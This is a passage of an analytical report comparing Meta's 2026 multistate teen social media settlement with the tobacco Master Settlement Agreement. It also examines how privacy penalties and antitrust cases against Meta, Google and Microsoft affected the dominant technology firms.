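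Meta's settlement protects it from fewer lawsuits than the MSA was meant to prevent for the cigarette companies. The MSA was meant to stop cities, counties and public schools from suing over the same conduct, but Meta's settlement expressly lets schools and other government bodies continue their suits, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Individuals and school districts have thousands of cases pending. If a thousand of the individuals each won as much as K. G. M., Meta and any other defendants would owe $6 billion, about half of what the states are certain to get. This is only an illustration, since later juries may award much less or nothing, and smokers took decades to collect on a verdict.

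The settlement gives Meta some protection against these plaintiffs, who cannot sue Meta for breaking its terms or rely on it as a legal standard of care elsewhere. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who still thought Meta would fail to "stop the bleeding" from the remaining lawsuits. Because of the antitrust exception, the settlement also gives Meta no protection against another case like the one the FTC brought over Instagram and WhatsApp.

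The Meta auditor's job has no real equivalent in the MSA, whose auditor calculates what each party owes. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal messages. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but it can reject the auditor's other recommendations. The courts that entered the consent judgments can enforce or change them.

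The public will learn less from the audits than it did from the tobacco settlement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the underlying data. The public will get only summaries. California's announcement of the terms, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists no equivalent of the public archive of internal documents that the cigarette companies had to create. By settling in the second week of the trial, Meta also avoided about two months of further evidence in open court. More documents may come out in the remaining cases.

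### Limits on the product

Meta's settlement changes the product itself, while the MSA changed only how companies could sell cigarettes. By default, users under 18 will have two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and they cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also block notifications overnight and during school hours, hide the number of likes from teenagers, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

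These limits will be harder to check than a ban on billboards, because anyone could see a billboard. They depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, and teenagers have a reason to lie about their age. The settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. If it does this badly, the other rules won't be applied to many of the people they are meant to protect.

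Critics also pointed to gaps in the settlement. Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that the feed never ends. Teenagers can ask for a feed in chronological order, but the personalised one remains. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which brings cases against technology companies, objected that the settlement relies too much on parents when the company could make the design safe from the start. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to require measurement of the harm young people experience, independently of Meta's own figures.

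Béjar's objection has some merit, since most of the rules specify features and the auditor could find Meta in full compliance even if teenagers were no better off. But a target for reducing harm would have been hard to write because Meta and the states disagreed about how much harm the platforms caused.

States can still pass stricter laws. Connecticut's attorney general called the settlement a floor, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta*. The state had already passed a law that goes further in some respects, barring companies from showing minors addictive algorithms without a parent's consent. Meta therefore did not get the preemption of stricter rules that Congress gave cigarette companies in the 1960s.

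### The payments that depend on rivals

Meta will owe the last ten instalments only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become subject to limits on teenagers that are substantively equivalent to its own. Any of them with profits above $10 billion must also owe the states an equal amount of money. YouTube's owner, Google, and TikTok would therefore have to pay, while Snap, which earns far less than that, would only have to accept the limits.

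Meta's summary mentions only YouTube and TikTok. Meta puts the contingent money at about $5.3 billion, a figure that apparently includes Texas, and expects each of the two companies to pay the same amount. Half of the contingent money would depend on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A rival can come under equivalent limits by signing a settlement or accepting a court order, through a state or federal law, or by adopting the limits voluntarily if someone verifies that it has done so. A law could meet the first condition but would be very unlikely to make Google owe the states $5 billion, so the money probably depends on lawsuits or the threat of them. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the payments would ever fall due, because the other companies were not in the case. The two sides replied that states were already suing those companies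 or working on legislation.

If the rivals join, Meta's own rules become stricter. The daily limit falls from two hours to one, and the night block grows from six hours to nine, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. YouTube and TikTok would also have to adopt the one-hour limit, according to News From The States. Meta is therefore asking its competitors to accept a stricter daily limit than the one it will follow until they join.

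The MSA penalised states that failed to act against companies outside the agreement, whereas Meta's settlement rewards states if other companies join. The states keep the guaranteed $12.2 billion even if TikTok ignores the deal, but they stand to collect more than $15 billion from the three companies together if Google and TikTok join. Both arrangements give governments a financial reason to impose the signatories' costs on other companies.

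The escrow laws, though, affected small cigarette makers that had mostly not taken part in the conduct the states sued over, whereas Meta's clause is aimed at companies with billions of users that face similar accusations. A rule that makes Google do what Meta does seems easier to defend than one that makes a new cigarette company set aside money against claims nobody has brought.

The settlement also departs from the tobacco model in how it treats the first company to settle. Liggett got very cheap terms for being the first to break with the cigarette industry. Under Meta's equal-terms clause, a state that settles comparable claims with TikTok on easier terms must also improve Meta's terms, which gives each state a reason to hold out for a full price from companies that settle later.

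Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, described the clause as an off-ramp for Meta's rivals. Google and TikTok could pay about $5.3 billion each and change their apps now, or face the states in court later. Calvert, who works on technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, did not assume that they would take it. The choice may be hard because a company that joins pays billions, gives up some of its teenage users' time, and ends Meta's disadvantage as the only large platform with these limits.

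A new app can undo the condition even after the rivals have met it. The app must resemble those of the existing companies and have at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row. Unlike an escrow law, this clause requires no payment from the newcomer. It protects Meta from being held to the strictest limits while teenagers move to an app that has none, and it gives the states a reason to pursue such an app quickly.

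### Meta's letter to its rivals

Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections. "We cannot do it alone," the company wrote. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told Fortune (2026) that teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps" and that the framework would work only if all of Meta's peers joined.

The argument is reasonable, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, which would leave the teenager no better off and Meta worse off. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agreed that the industry needed a common standard but wondered why it had taken a trial for Meta to reach that view. Stonelake also thought the clause could give Meta leverage over its competitors.

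It isn't clear that Meta wants YouTube and TikTok to accept. If they do, Meta owes about $5 billion more and has to halve its daily limit. If they refuse, Meta keeps the money and the looser limit, and can blame them for whatever the settlement fails to achieve. But it would also lose some teenagers' time to apps without limits, and teenagers who get used to another app may keep using it as adults. Outsiders don't know how these effects compare, though Meta may have a rough idea. Sending the letter was easy whichever outcome Meta wanted, so it is weak evidence of what the company hopes for.

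### Regulation by settlement

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the settlement includes restrictions on speech that states could not impose directly under the First Amendment. Meta can agree to such restrictions, and a court can then enforce them. Similarly, in the MSA, the tobacco companies accepted advertising limits that might have been struck down as unconstitutional if states had passed them as laws. The objection is stronger in Meta's case because the limits also affect what teenagers can read and post, and teenagers were not parties to the settlement.

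The other objection is regulatory capture, in which public bodies serve the industry they are meant to regulate. Calvert lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal, and Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* discusses the same risk along with barriers to competition. Age checks and night modes are cheap for a company of Meta's size but may be expensive for a small one, so the settlement's requirements could help the largest platforms if they become law.

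Unlike the states' MSA income, which depends on cigarette sales, their guaranteed income from Meta does not depend on how many people use its platforms. The states do have a stake in Meta remaining able to pay $1.17 billion a year, but that is hardly in doubt. The worry about capture therefore rests mainly on the clause about rivals, under which the states earn more if they extend Meta's terms to other companies.

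Neither YouTube nor TikTok responded to Fortune's requests for comment on the day of the settlement, and in early September Calvert still thought they might not adopt the terms. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday promised after the settlement to keep pursuing other social media companies. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, whose deal with Meta includes a two-hour daily limit and stricter age checks, was also suing TikTok. The Texas Tribune reported in August that the case was likely to go to trial in the autumn.

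## Do privacy penalties and privacy laws weaken the largest platforms?

Meta's August 2026 settlement over teen safety also ended a much older dispute over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The guaranteed $12.2 billion includes $459,293,017.80 for the scandal. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) reports that 46 states and two territories will share this money. In return, they gave up their claims over the scandal, including future claims based on facts that nobody yet knows.

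Meta took in that much every 20 hours in 2025. Platforms can't pass such penalties on to customers the way cigarette makers passed on the cost of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), so if privacy enforcement also leaves the leading firms secure, the reason must be different. The penalties may be too small to matter, or privacy laws may hurt smaller competitors more.

### What the penalties cost

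Facebook was already subject to a 2012 privacy order when the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The two settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, or 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year. A new 20-year order required a privacy committee of independent directors, an outside assessor, privacy reviews of new products and quarterly certificates of compliance from Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook could still collect data and use it to sell advertising, with a few exceptions, such as phone numbers that users had given for security. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it protected the company and its executives from claims the FTC had not investigated.

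Some Facebook shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had overpaid the FTC by billions of dollars to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. The two sides settled the $8 billion lawsuit in 2025 for $190 million, after one day of trial. Meta also promised a better whistleblower programme and a new insider trading policy, according to *Meta Will Pay $190M, Change Policies To End $8B Privacy Suit* (Konnath, 2025).

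Investors seemed relieved by the FTC's penalty. When newspapers reported the $5 billion figure on 12 July 2019, Facebook's shares rose 1.8%, adding about $10 billion to its value. After allowing for a rise of about 0.5% in the market that day, the abnormal return was roughly 1.2%, or $7 billion. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the amount was little surprise, but they may have feared stricter terms. The scandal that led to the penalty had hurt the shares more. They fell about 18% in ten days in March 2018, but recovered by mid-May.

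The table sets the main penalties against each company's worldwide revenue in the year before.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| Amazon, Luxembourg's regulator, 2021 | €746 million (about $890 million) | 0.2% |
| Google, 40 US states, 2022 | $391.5 million | 0.15% |
| Meta, users' class action, 2022 | $725 million | 0.6% |
| Meta, Ireland's regulator, 2023 | €1.2 billion (about $1.3 billion) | 1.1% |
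| Meta, Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | 1% |
| Google, Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta, states' Cambridge Analytica claims, 2026 | $459 million | 0.2% |
| Meta, New Mexico, 2026 (Meta plans to appeal) | $25 billion | 12% |

State officials described Google's 2022 location-tracking deal as the largest of its kind in US history, according to Fortune (2022). Texas alone later got more than three times as much. Its case against Meta concerned software that recognised faces in photographs, a feature Meta had switched off in 2021. Meta had five years to pay the $1.4 billion, which was about 0.1% of its market value and far too little for an event study to detect. Google's settlement with Texas covered location tracking, private browsing and biometric data such as voiceprints. Google said it had changed the policies at issue long before, and it did not have to change any products.

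Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, little more than a quarter of the maximum of about $4.7 billion. The fine was still the largest in the law's first seven years, ahead of Luxembourg's fine against Amazon and Ireland's €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of its fine.

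The Irish regulator also ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which threatened the company far more than the fine did. In July 2023, before the deadline, the European Union and the United States agreed on new rules that made the transfers lawful.

### New Mexico's $25 billion

Only New Mexico has won a sum that would be large even for Meta. The state sued in 2021, accusing the company of lying about who could see users' data and how it handled hate speech and misinformation. On 25 September 2026 jurors found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). They counted one violation for each person in each statement's audience, for a total of 43,899,720. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed about $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced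 this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judgment grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. The first year's growth alone would exceed the cap.

Meta called the order a "tax on speech" and said it made doing business in New Mexico all but impossible. The second complaint has some basis. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, and if each brings in as much as the average American, Meta's revenue there is probably around half a billion dollars a year. The penalty would equal about fifty years of that revenue.

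Higher courts threw out the huge awards against cigarette companies in Florida and Illinois. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that legal experts expect Meta to have a good argument for a reduction. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was more cautious because New Mexico's law sets a penalty for each violation, so a huge total is not automatically unconstitutional.

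Investors barely reacted when Meta was ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) was reporting the order about two hours before the stock market closed on 21 October, but Meta's shares ended the day up 0.47%, according to *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Straits Times that Meta was worth nearly $2 trillion and would probably drag the case out. At that valuation, a $25 billion payment that was both certain and unexpected should have cut the share price by about 1.3%. But investors had known since the verdict that a large penalty was coming, because the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, so the small movement is only modest evidence that they expect Meta to win on appeal.

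Later that day, Meta reported a quarterly profit almost 50% below what investors had expected, mostly because of the August settlement, but its shares rose as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Eight years of privacy cases had not driven away users or advertisers. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps every day in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

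### Why a privacy law can favour large firms

The most obvious advantage of size is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, records of what data it holds and a way to delete that data on request, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. If this costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.0005% for Meta.

Requiring consent also favours well-known services. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models a market in which each firm must get each user's consent once. If reading and accepting a request is as much trouble to a user as losing 10 cents, the user will not bother for a specialist site they would visit once for 5 cents' worth of enjoyment, but will readily consent to a general site worth 5 cents a day for a year. The effect is strongest where services are free,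 because a small site cannot make up for the trouble by cutting its price.

Limits on data sharing may favour the largest platforms. An independent advertising company tracks people by collecting data from many sites it does not own. Google can learn much the same from its own search engine, video service and phone software. A rule that restricts transfers between companies therefore blocks the independent company's tracking but leaves much of Google's data untouched. Google planned to block third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies recognise a visitor on different sites. Britain's competition authority intervened because the change might have strengthened Google's own advertising business, and Google later dropped the plan.

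Law can also restrict how a company uses its own data. Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook in 2019 not to combine data from its different services without consent, and the EU's top court backed the authority in 2023. That November, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription. Its European revenue kept growing, so even a rule aimed at its main advantage did no obvious damage, at least given how Meta chose to comply.

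### What happened after the GDPR

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected companies that supply websites with software for tasks such as selling advertising or counting visitors. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. A week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%.

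The study measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the squares, so a few large shares produce a high number. For example, three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If their shares change to 60%, 25% and 15%, the score rises 17% to 4,450. Most of the increase in the study came from suppliers that used personal data, especially from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. Both firms lost some websites, but their competitors lost proportionately more.

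By the end of 2018, the overall fall in supplier use and rise in concentration had disappeared. Both persisted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that websites dropped smaller suppliers because they feared enforcement, then brought suppliers back when regulators issued few fines.

Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a similar result in a different sample of more than 110,000 websites, which they followed from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Every major supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively little and gained market share in advertising and in measuring visitors. Websites outside the law's reach also cut back, so a simple comparison between European and foreign sites may understate the effect.

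*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 publishers' websites from May 2017 to the end of 2019. It found that the law reduced the number of trackers, the pieces of software that record visitors' behaviour, by about four per site, or 15% below what would otherwise have been expected. But it found no effect on advertising trackers, where Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found a lasting change. This weakens the evidence for lasting concentration but does not refute it, because the samples differ greatly in size and the later study did not set out to measure market shares.

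Research on other businesses is also mixed. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the entry of new ones. Fewer new apps means fewer future rivals for the platforms, but the estimate depends on timing and may include the effects of other changes in the store. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that a company supplying data to online travel sites observed 12.5% fewer consumers after the law. It could track the remaining consumers for longer, and advertisers valued them more, which made up for part of the loss, so the law was not always fatal to smaller data companies.

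The GDPR probably did give Google and Facebook a relative advantage, but the best evidence covers only months. The MSA's escrow laws have lasted much longer. Platform firms have helped write some American state privacy bills, which suggests that they do not fear every form of regulation.

### Apple's tracking change

Apple's requirement that apps ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites did more visible damage to Meta than any other privacy rule. It took effect on iPhones in April 2021, and most users refused tracking. Meta could no longer see as easily whether someone who saw an advertisement on Facebook went on to buy the product, which made its advertising harder to target and measure.

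Meta expected Apple's change to reduce its 2022 sales by $10 billion, which was 8.5% of its 2021 revenue and twice the FTC's penalty. The day after Meta gave investors that estimate in February 2022, its shares fell 26%, wiping out more than $230 billion in market value, a record for an American company at the time. Apple's change can't explain the whole fall, because Meta also reported its first drop in daily users and growing competition from TikTok. Meta's annual revenue fell 1% in 2022, its first annual decline.

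Apple's rule was stronger than most privacy laws for two reasons. Apple wrote the consent question itself, whereas companies under the GDPR write their own and can make refusing tedious. Apple could also ban an app from the App Store for breaking the rule, without going to court.

Meta recovered by relying more on data from its own apps and on AI to predict who would respond to an advertisement. Its revenue rose 16% in 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor et al., 2024) found that small online shops that depended on Meta's advertising also lost sales.

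Apple also had a commercial interest in the rule, because it sells advertising in its App Store and the rule did not count Apple's use of its own customers' data as tracking. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had introduced the rule, finding that this particularly harmed small publishers. The rule hurt one dominant firm, but it also showed how much another could decide on its own.

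### What became of the orders

The FTC has been trying since May 2023 to strengthen the order from its 2019 settlement with Meta, which a court approved in 2020. It proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18 and to delay new products until an assessor approved them. Meta went to court to stop the changes. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceedings, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional challenges was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024).

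Meta did better with a narrower argument. The settlement attached the FTC's order to a court order, and the FTC claimed it could revise its order. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes Meta's argument that only the court could. In May 2025 the appeals court ruled that the trial court had kept authority over the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). The government was still defending the FTC's power in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). More than three years after the FTC proposed the stricter terms, Meta has not had to follow them.

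In September 2026 the FTC also tried to end an order early, asking a federal judge to approve a children's privacy settlement with TikTok that would have cancelled an earlier consent judgment against the company. The judge refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

The states have less power over Meta's use of data than they had before August 2026. *Meta uses $17bn US social media deal to turn the page* (Dinzeo, 2026) described the settlement as removing a major part of Meta's remaining legal risk from Cambridge Analytica. EPIC objected that the settlement does not restrict the data practices that let Meta design its apps to hold people's attention, so Meta can keep collecting behavioural data for that purpose. Meta's main remaining state-court risk over the scandal is in New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement.

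## How have dominant technology firms responded to antitrust cases?

Antitrust enforcers have asked judges to break up technology companies, whereas privacy regulators have mostly sought financial penalties. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but the order never took effect. Since 2025, judges have refused twice to break up Google and once to break up Meta.

The earlier monopoly cases against IBM, AT&T and above all Microsoft may be a better guide than tobacco to how technology firms respond to antitrust cases. Smokers and states had to show that cigarettes made people ill, but the government could accept that Windows was useful and still win by showing that Microsoft had kept rivals out. Tobacco companies disputed medical research and argued that their customers knew the risks. A company accused of monopoly gains little from the first defense and cannot use the second. Critics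 still compared Microsoft to the tobacco industry, long before anyone made the comparison with Facebook. In Common Cause's *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000), the group's president, Scott Harshbarger, said Microsoft seemed to have "taken a page from the Philip Morris playbook".

### How Microsoft lost the trial and kept the company

By the late 1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because most programs ran on it. Netscape's web browser threatened this position because programmers could write software that ran through the browser on any operating system. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and used its contracts with computer makers to discourage them from promoting Netscape's.

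The Justice Department settled a complaint against Microsoft in 1994. In October 1997 it accused the company of breaking the settlement and asked for a penalty of $1 million a day, according to CNNfn's *Microsoft case in brief* (2001). On 18 May 1998 the department and 20 states filed a much broader lawsuit. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard 76 days of trial and found in November 1999 that Microsoft had a monopoly. Nearly four months of settlement talks failed. On 3 April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the law, and on 7 June he ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software, such as Office.

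In June 2001 the federal appeal court in Washington unanimously upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but cancelled the order to break up the company. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) gives three reasons for cancelling it. The trial judge, Jackson, had relied partly on findings that the appeal judges reversed, had refused to hear evidence on disputed facts about the remedy, and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. Microsoft's lawyers contributed to the first two reasons by defeating some of the claims and asking for the hearing, but Microsoft was lucky that Jackson gave the interviews.

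The appeal judges also worried that six years was "an eternity in the computer industry". By the time a court orders a company to change its behaviour, that behaviour may be obsolete, and a court that orders a break-up has to guess what the market will look like afterwards. Delay helped cigarette companies because the smokers who sued them ran out of money. In technology, the market that the lawsuit is about can also change during the delay.

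On 6 September 2001 the Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, stopped seeking to break up Microsoft and dropped its claim that the company had illegally tied its browser to Windows. The Justice Department (2001) said it wanted "prompt, effective and certain relief for consumers". The two sides settled two months later, and *Department of Justice and Microsoft Corporation Reach Effective Settlement on Antitrust Lawsuit* (2001) sets out the terms. For five years Microsoft had to let computer makers install rival software, license Windows to the largest of them on uniform terms, and give other developers the technical information its own programs used to work with Windows. Three computer experts would work full-time at the company, with access to its source code, to help enforce the terms. Microsoft paid no fine and kept Windows and Office in one company. A new judge, Colleen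 Kollar-Kotelly, approved the consent judgment in November 2002.

### Paying the rivals

The finding against Microsoft survived, so companies that Microsoft had harmed could rely on it in their own lawsuits. American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Microsoft settled with the companies one at a time. AOL, which had bought Netscape, got $750 million in 2003. In 2004 Novell got $536 million, and Sun Microsystems got $700 million for its antitrust claims, or $1.95 billion including patents and licence fees. In 2005 IBM got $775 million plus $75 million in credit for Microsoft software, according to Microsoft (2005), and RealNetworks got a deal worth $761 million.

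Directions on Microsoft's *The Antitrust Price Tag* (October 2005) calculated that Microsoft had paid more than $5.6 billion since 2003 in antitrust settlements and a European fine of $613 million. The figure leaves out settlements with consumers, which Microsoft valued at nearly $2 billion. Those consisted mostly of vouchers, and nobody knows how many people used them.

Microsoft could afford to settle. eWeek's *Analysts* quoted Laura DiDio of the Yankee Group, a research firm, who described the strategy as "settle, settle, settle" and pointed to Microsoft's $60 billion in cash. The payments also removed critics. AOL and Sun had complained to the European Commission, and in eWeek's *Microsoft Moves Closer to Wiping Its Antitrust Slate Clean*, Microsoft executive Brad Smith said that RealNetworks was "now really standing alone" in Europe. RealNetworks settled the next year. But the Commission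 could proceed without the complainants, and it fined Microsoft about €1.7 billion more between 2006 and 2013.

The cigarette companies paid governments and recovered the money by charging smokers more. Microsoft paid its competitors and, like Meta, probably could not recover the money by raising its prices.

### What Microsoft's lobbying achieved

In 1995 Microsoft had one lobbyist near Washington, who worked from a sales office in Maryland. Common Cause found that the company spent more than $10.5 million on lobbying between 1997 and 1999. It spent about $6.5 million a year in 2001 and 2002 and $8.7 million in 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Following Microsoft's Money* (2004). The spending kept rising after the settlement, so the antitrust case can't be the only reason for it; a spokeswoman mentioned spam legislation.

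Fortune (2002) reported that Microsoft and its employees gave $4.6 million to federal candidates and parties in the 2000 election, more than any company except AT&T. In the week before Judge Jackson's April 2000 ruling, Microsoft and its executives gave the national parties $286,542, more than they had given to federal candidates and parties between 1989 and 1996. Microsoft also gave $380,000 to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a campaign group that offered free T-shirts to Floridians who signed letters objecting to their attorney general's part in the lawsuit.

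It is hard to show that this money bought any result. In 1999 Microsoft lobbied Congress to cut the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Congress refused. South Carolina's attorney general left the lawsuit three weeks after Microsoft gave $25,000 to the state's Republican Party, but a spokesman said the attorney general had not known about the gift. The other 19 states continued the suit.

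Critics saw the 2001 settlement as the main benefit of Microsoft's lobbying. In *Declaration of Edward Roeder*, Roeder told the court that the Bush administration had given away a legal victory after an unprecedented campaign of political influence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group funded by Microsoft's rivals, commissioned the declaration to oppose the settlement. Its president, Ed Black, had told Fortune that Microsoft's lobbying "borders on obstruction of justice". Microsoft denied lobbying law enforcement officials to drop the case. The CCIA settled with Microsoft in 2004.

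### Did a change of government save Microsoft?

In 2000, Common Cause predicted that a new administration might press for a settlement or enforce the result weakly. The Bush administration did reverse its predecessor's policy, and the timing fits that prediction. But the appeal court had already cancelled the break-up of Microsoft and set a stricter test for the browser claim, so a Justice Department that still wanted to split the company would have had to argue for it again before a new judge.

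The states' case is a rough test of how much the administration mattered. Nine states and the District of Columbia rejected the settlement and asked Kollar-Kotelly for stricter rules without the department's help. She refused most of their requests, and the appeal court upheld her decision in 2004. The test is incomplete because the states did not ask for a break-up, but it suggests that the courts limited the remedy at least as much as the White House did.

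The IBM and AT&T cases are further evidence against a purely political explanation. The government sued IBM in January 1969, in the last week of the Johnson administration, for selling hardware, software and support as a package. The trial began six years later and lasted more than six years. *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* (Crandall and Jackson, 2011) compares two computers that IBM introduced while the case was pending, one in 1970 at about $700,000 and the personal computer in 1981 at about $1,500. The Reagan administration dropped the case as "without merit" on 8 January 1982. On the same day, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies to end a case that began in 1974. The same official, William Baxter, was responsible for both decisions, so a change of government can't explain why the outcomes differed.

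AT&T also gained from the deal, which freed it from a 1956 settlement that had kept it out of the computer business. Crandall and Jackson doubt that the break-up was necessary. Canada's long-distance market became competitive faster without one, and in the United States the former local companies eventually bought the long-distance carriers. IBM was not broken up but may have lost more. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2021), in *Popular outrage, not economics, will determine the fate of Big Tech*, argue that the pressure on IBM to sell software separately from its machines opened the market in which Microsoft grew.

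### What investors thought of enforcement

Bittlingmayer and Hazlett (2000), in *DOS Kapital*, examined how an index of 159 computer companies, excluding Microsoft, responded to 29 reports of federal action against Microsoft from 1991 to 1997. If Microsoft was shutting out competitors, news of enforcement should have raised the share prices of companies that competed with it or sold products for use with Windows. The index instead fell on these reports, by more than $1 billion on average, and rose on eight occasions when enforcers retreated or suffered a setback. Bittlingmayer and Hazlett took this as strong evidence against the combined claim that Microsoft's conduct was anticompetitive and that enforcement made the industry more efficient.

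Either half of that claim could be false. Microsoft may have been shutting out rivals while investors expected the government to make things worse. A broad index of computer companies also includes many that earned more when Windows sold well, and it leaves out rivals that were too young to be listed or never got started. The reports end before the 1998 lawsuit, so the study can't show what investors thought of a break-up.

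Microsoft's investors seem to have feared a break-up much more than payments to rivals and regulators. On 3 April 2000, the first trading day after settlement talks collapsed, Microsoft's shares fell 14.5%, or about $80 billion, while the S&P 500 rose 0.5%. Investors were turning against technology shares that spring, so the case may not explain the whole fall. But even a third of that $80 billion would be more than four times what Microsoft paid its rivals and the European Commission by October 2005.

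Alphabet's shares rose about 9% in a day in September 2025, adding roughly $230 billion to the company's market value, after a judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. They rose a further 45% over the following year, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), but enthusiasm for AI probably explains most of that.

### The current American cases

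The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | The company's response | What it has given up | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search (2020) | Fought, and offered looser contracts | Exclusive distribution deals and some search data | Both sides are appealing |
| Google, advertising technology (2023) | Fought, and offered conduct changes | Some control over its advertising tools | Google is appealing |
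| Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp (2020) | Offered money, then fought | Nothing | Meta won in 2025; the FTC appealed |
| Amazon, online store (2023) | Fighting | Nothing | Awaiting trial |
| Apple, iPhone (2024) | Fighting | Nothing | Awaiting trial |
| Epic Games against Apple (2020) | Fought, and complied narrowly | Its 27% charge on purchases outside the App Store | At the Supreme Court |

Google lost the search case in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally kept its monopoly by paying phone and browser makers to use its search engine by default. It had paid $26 billion for such placement in 2021. The Justice Department asked Mehta to order the sale of Chrome, while Google offered to loosen its contracts for three years. Mehta's order was closer to Google's offer. It banned exclusive contracts and made Google share some data with competitors, but let it keep paying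 for default placement.

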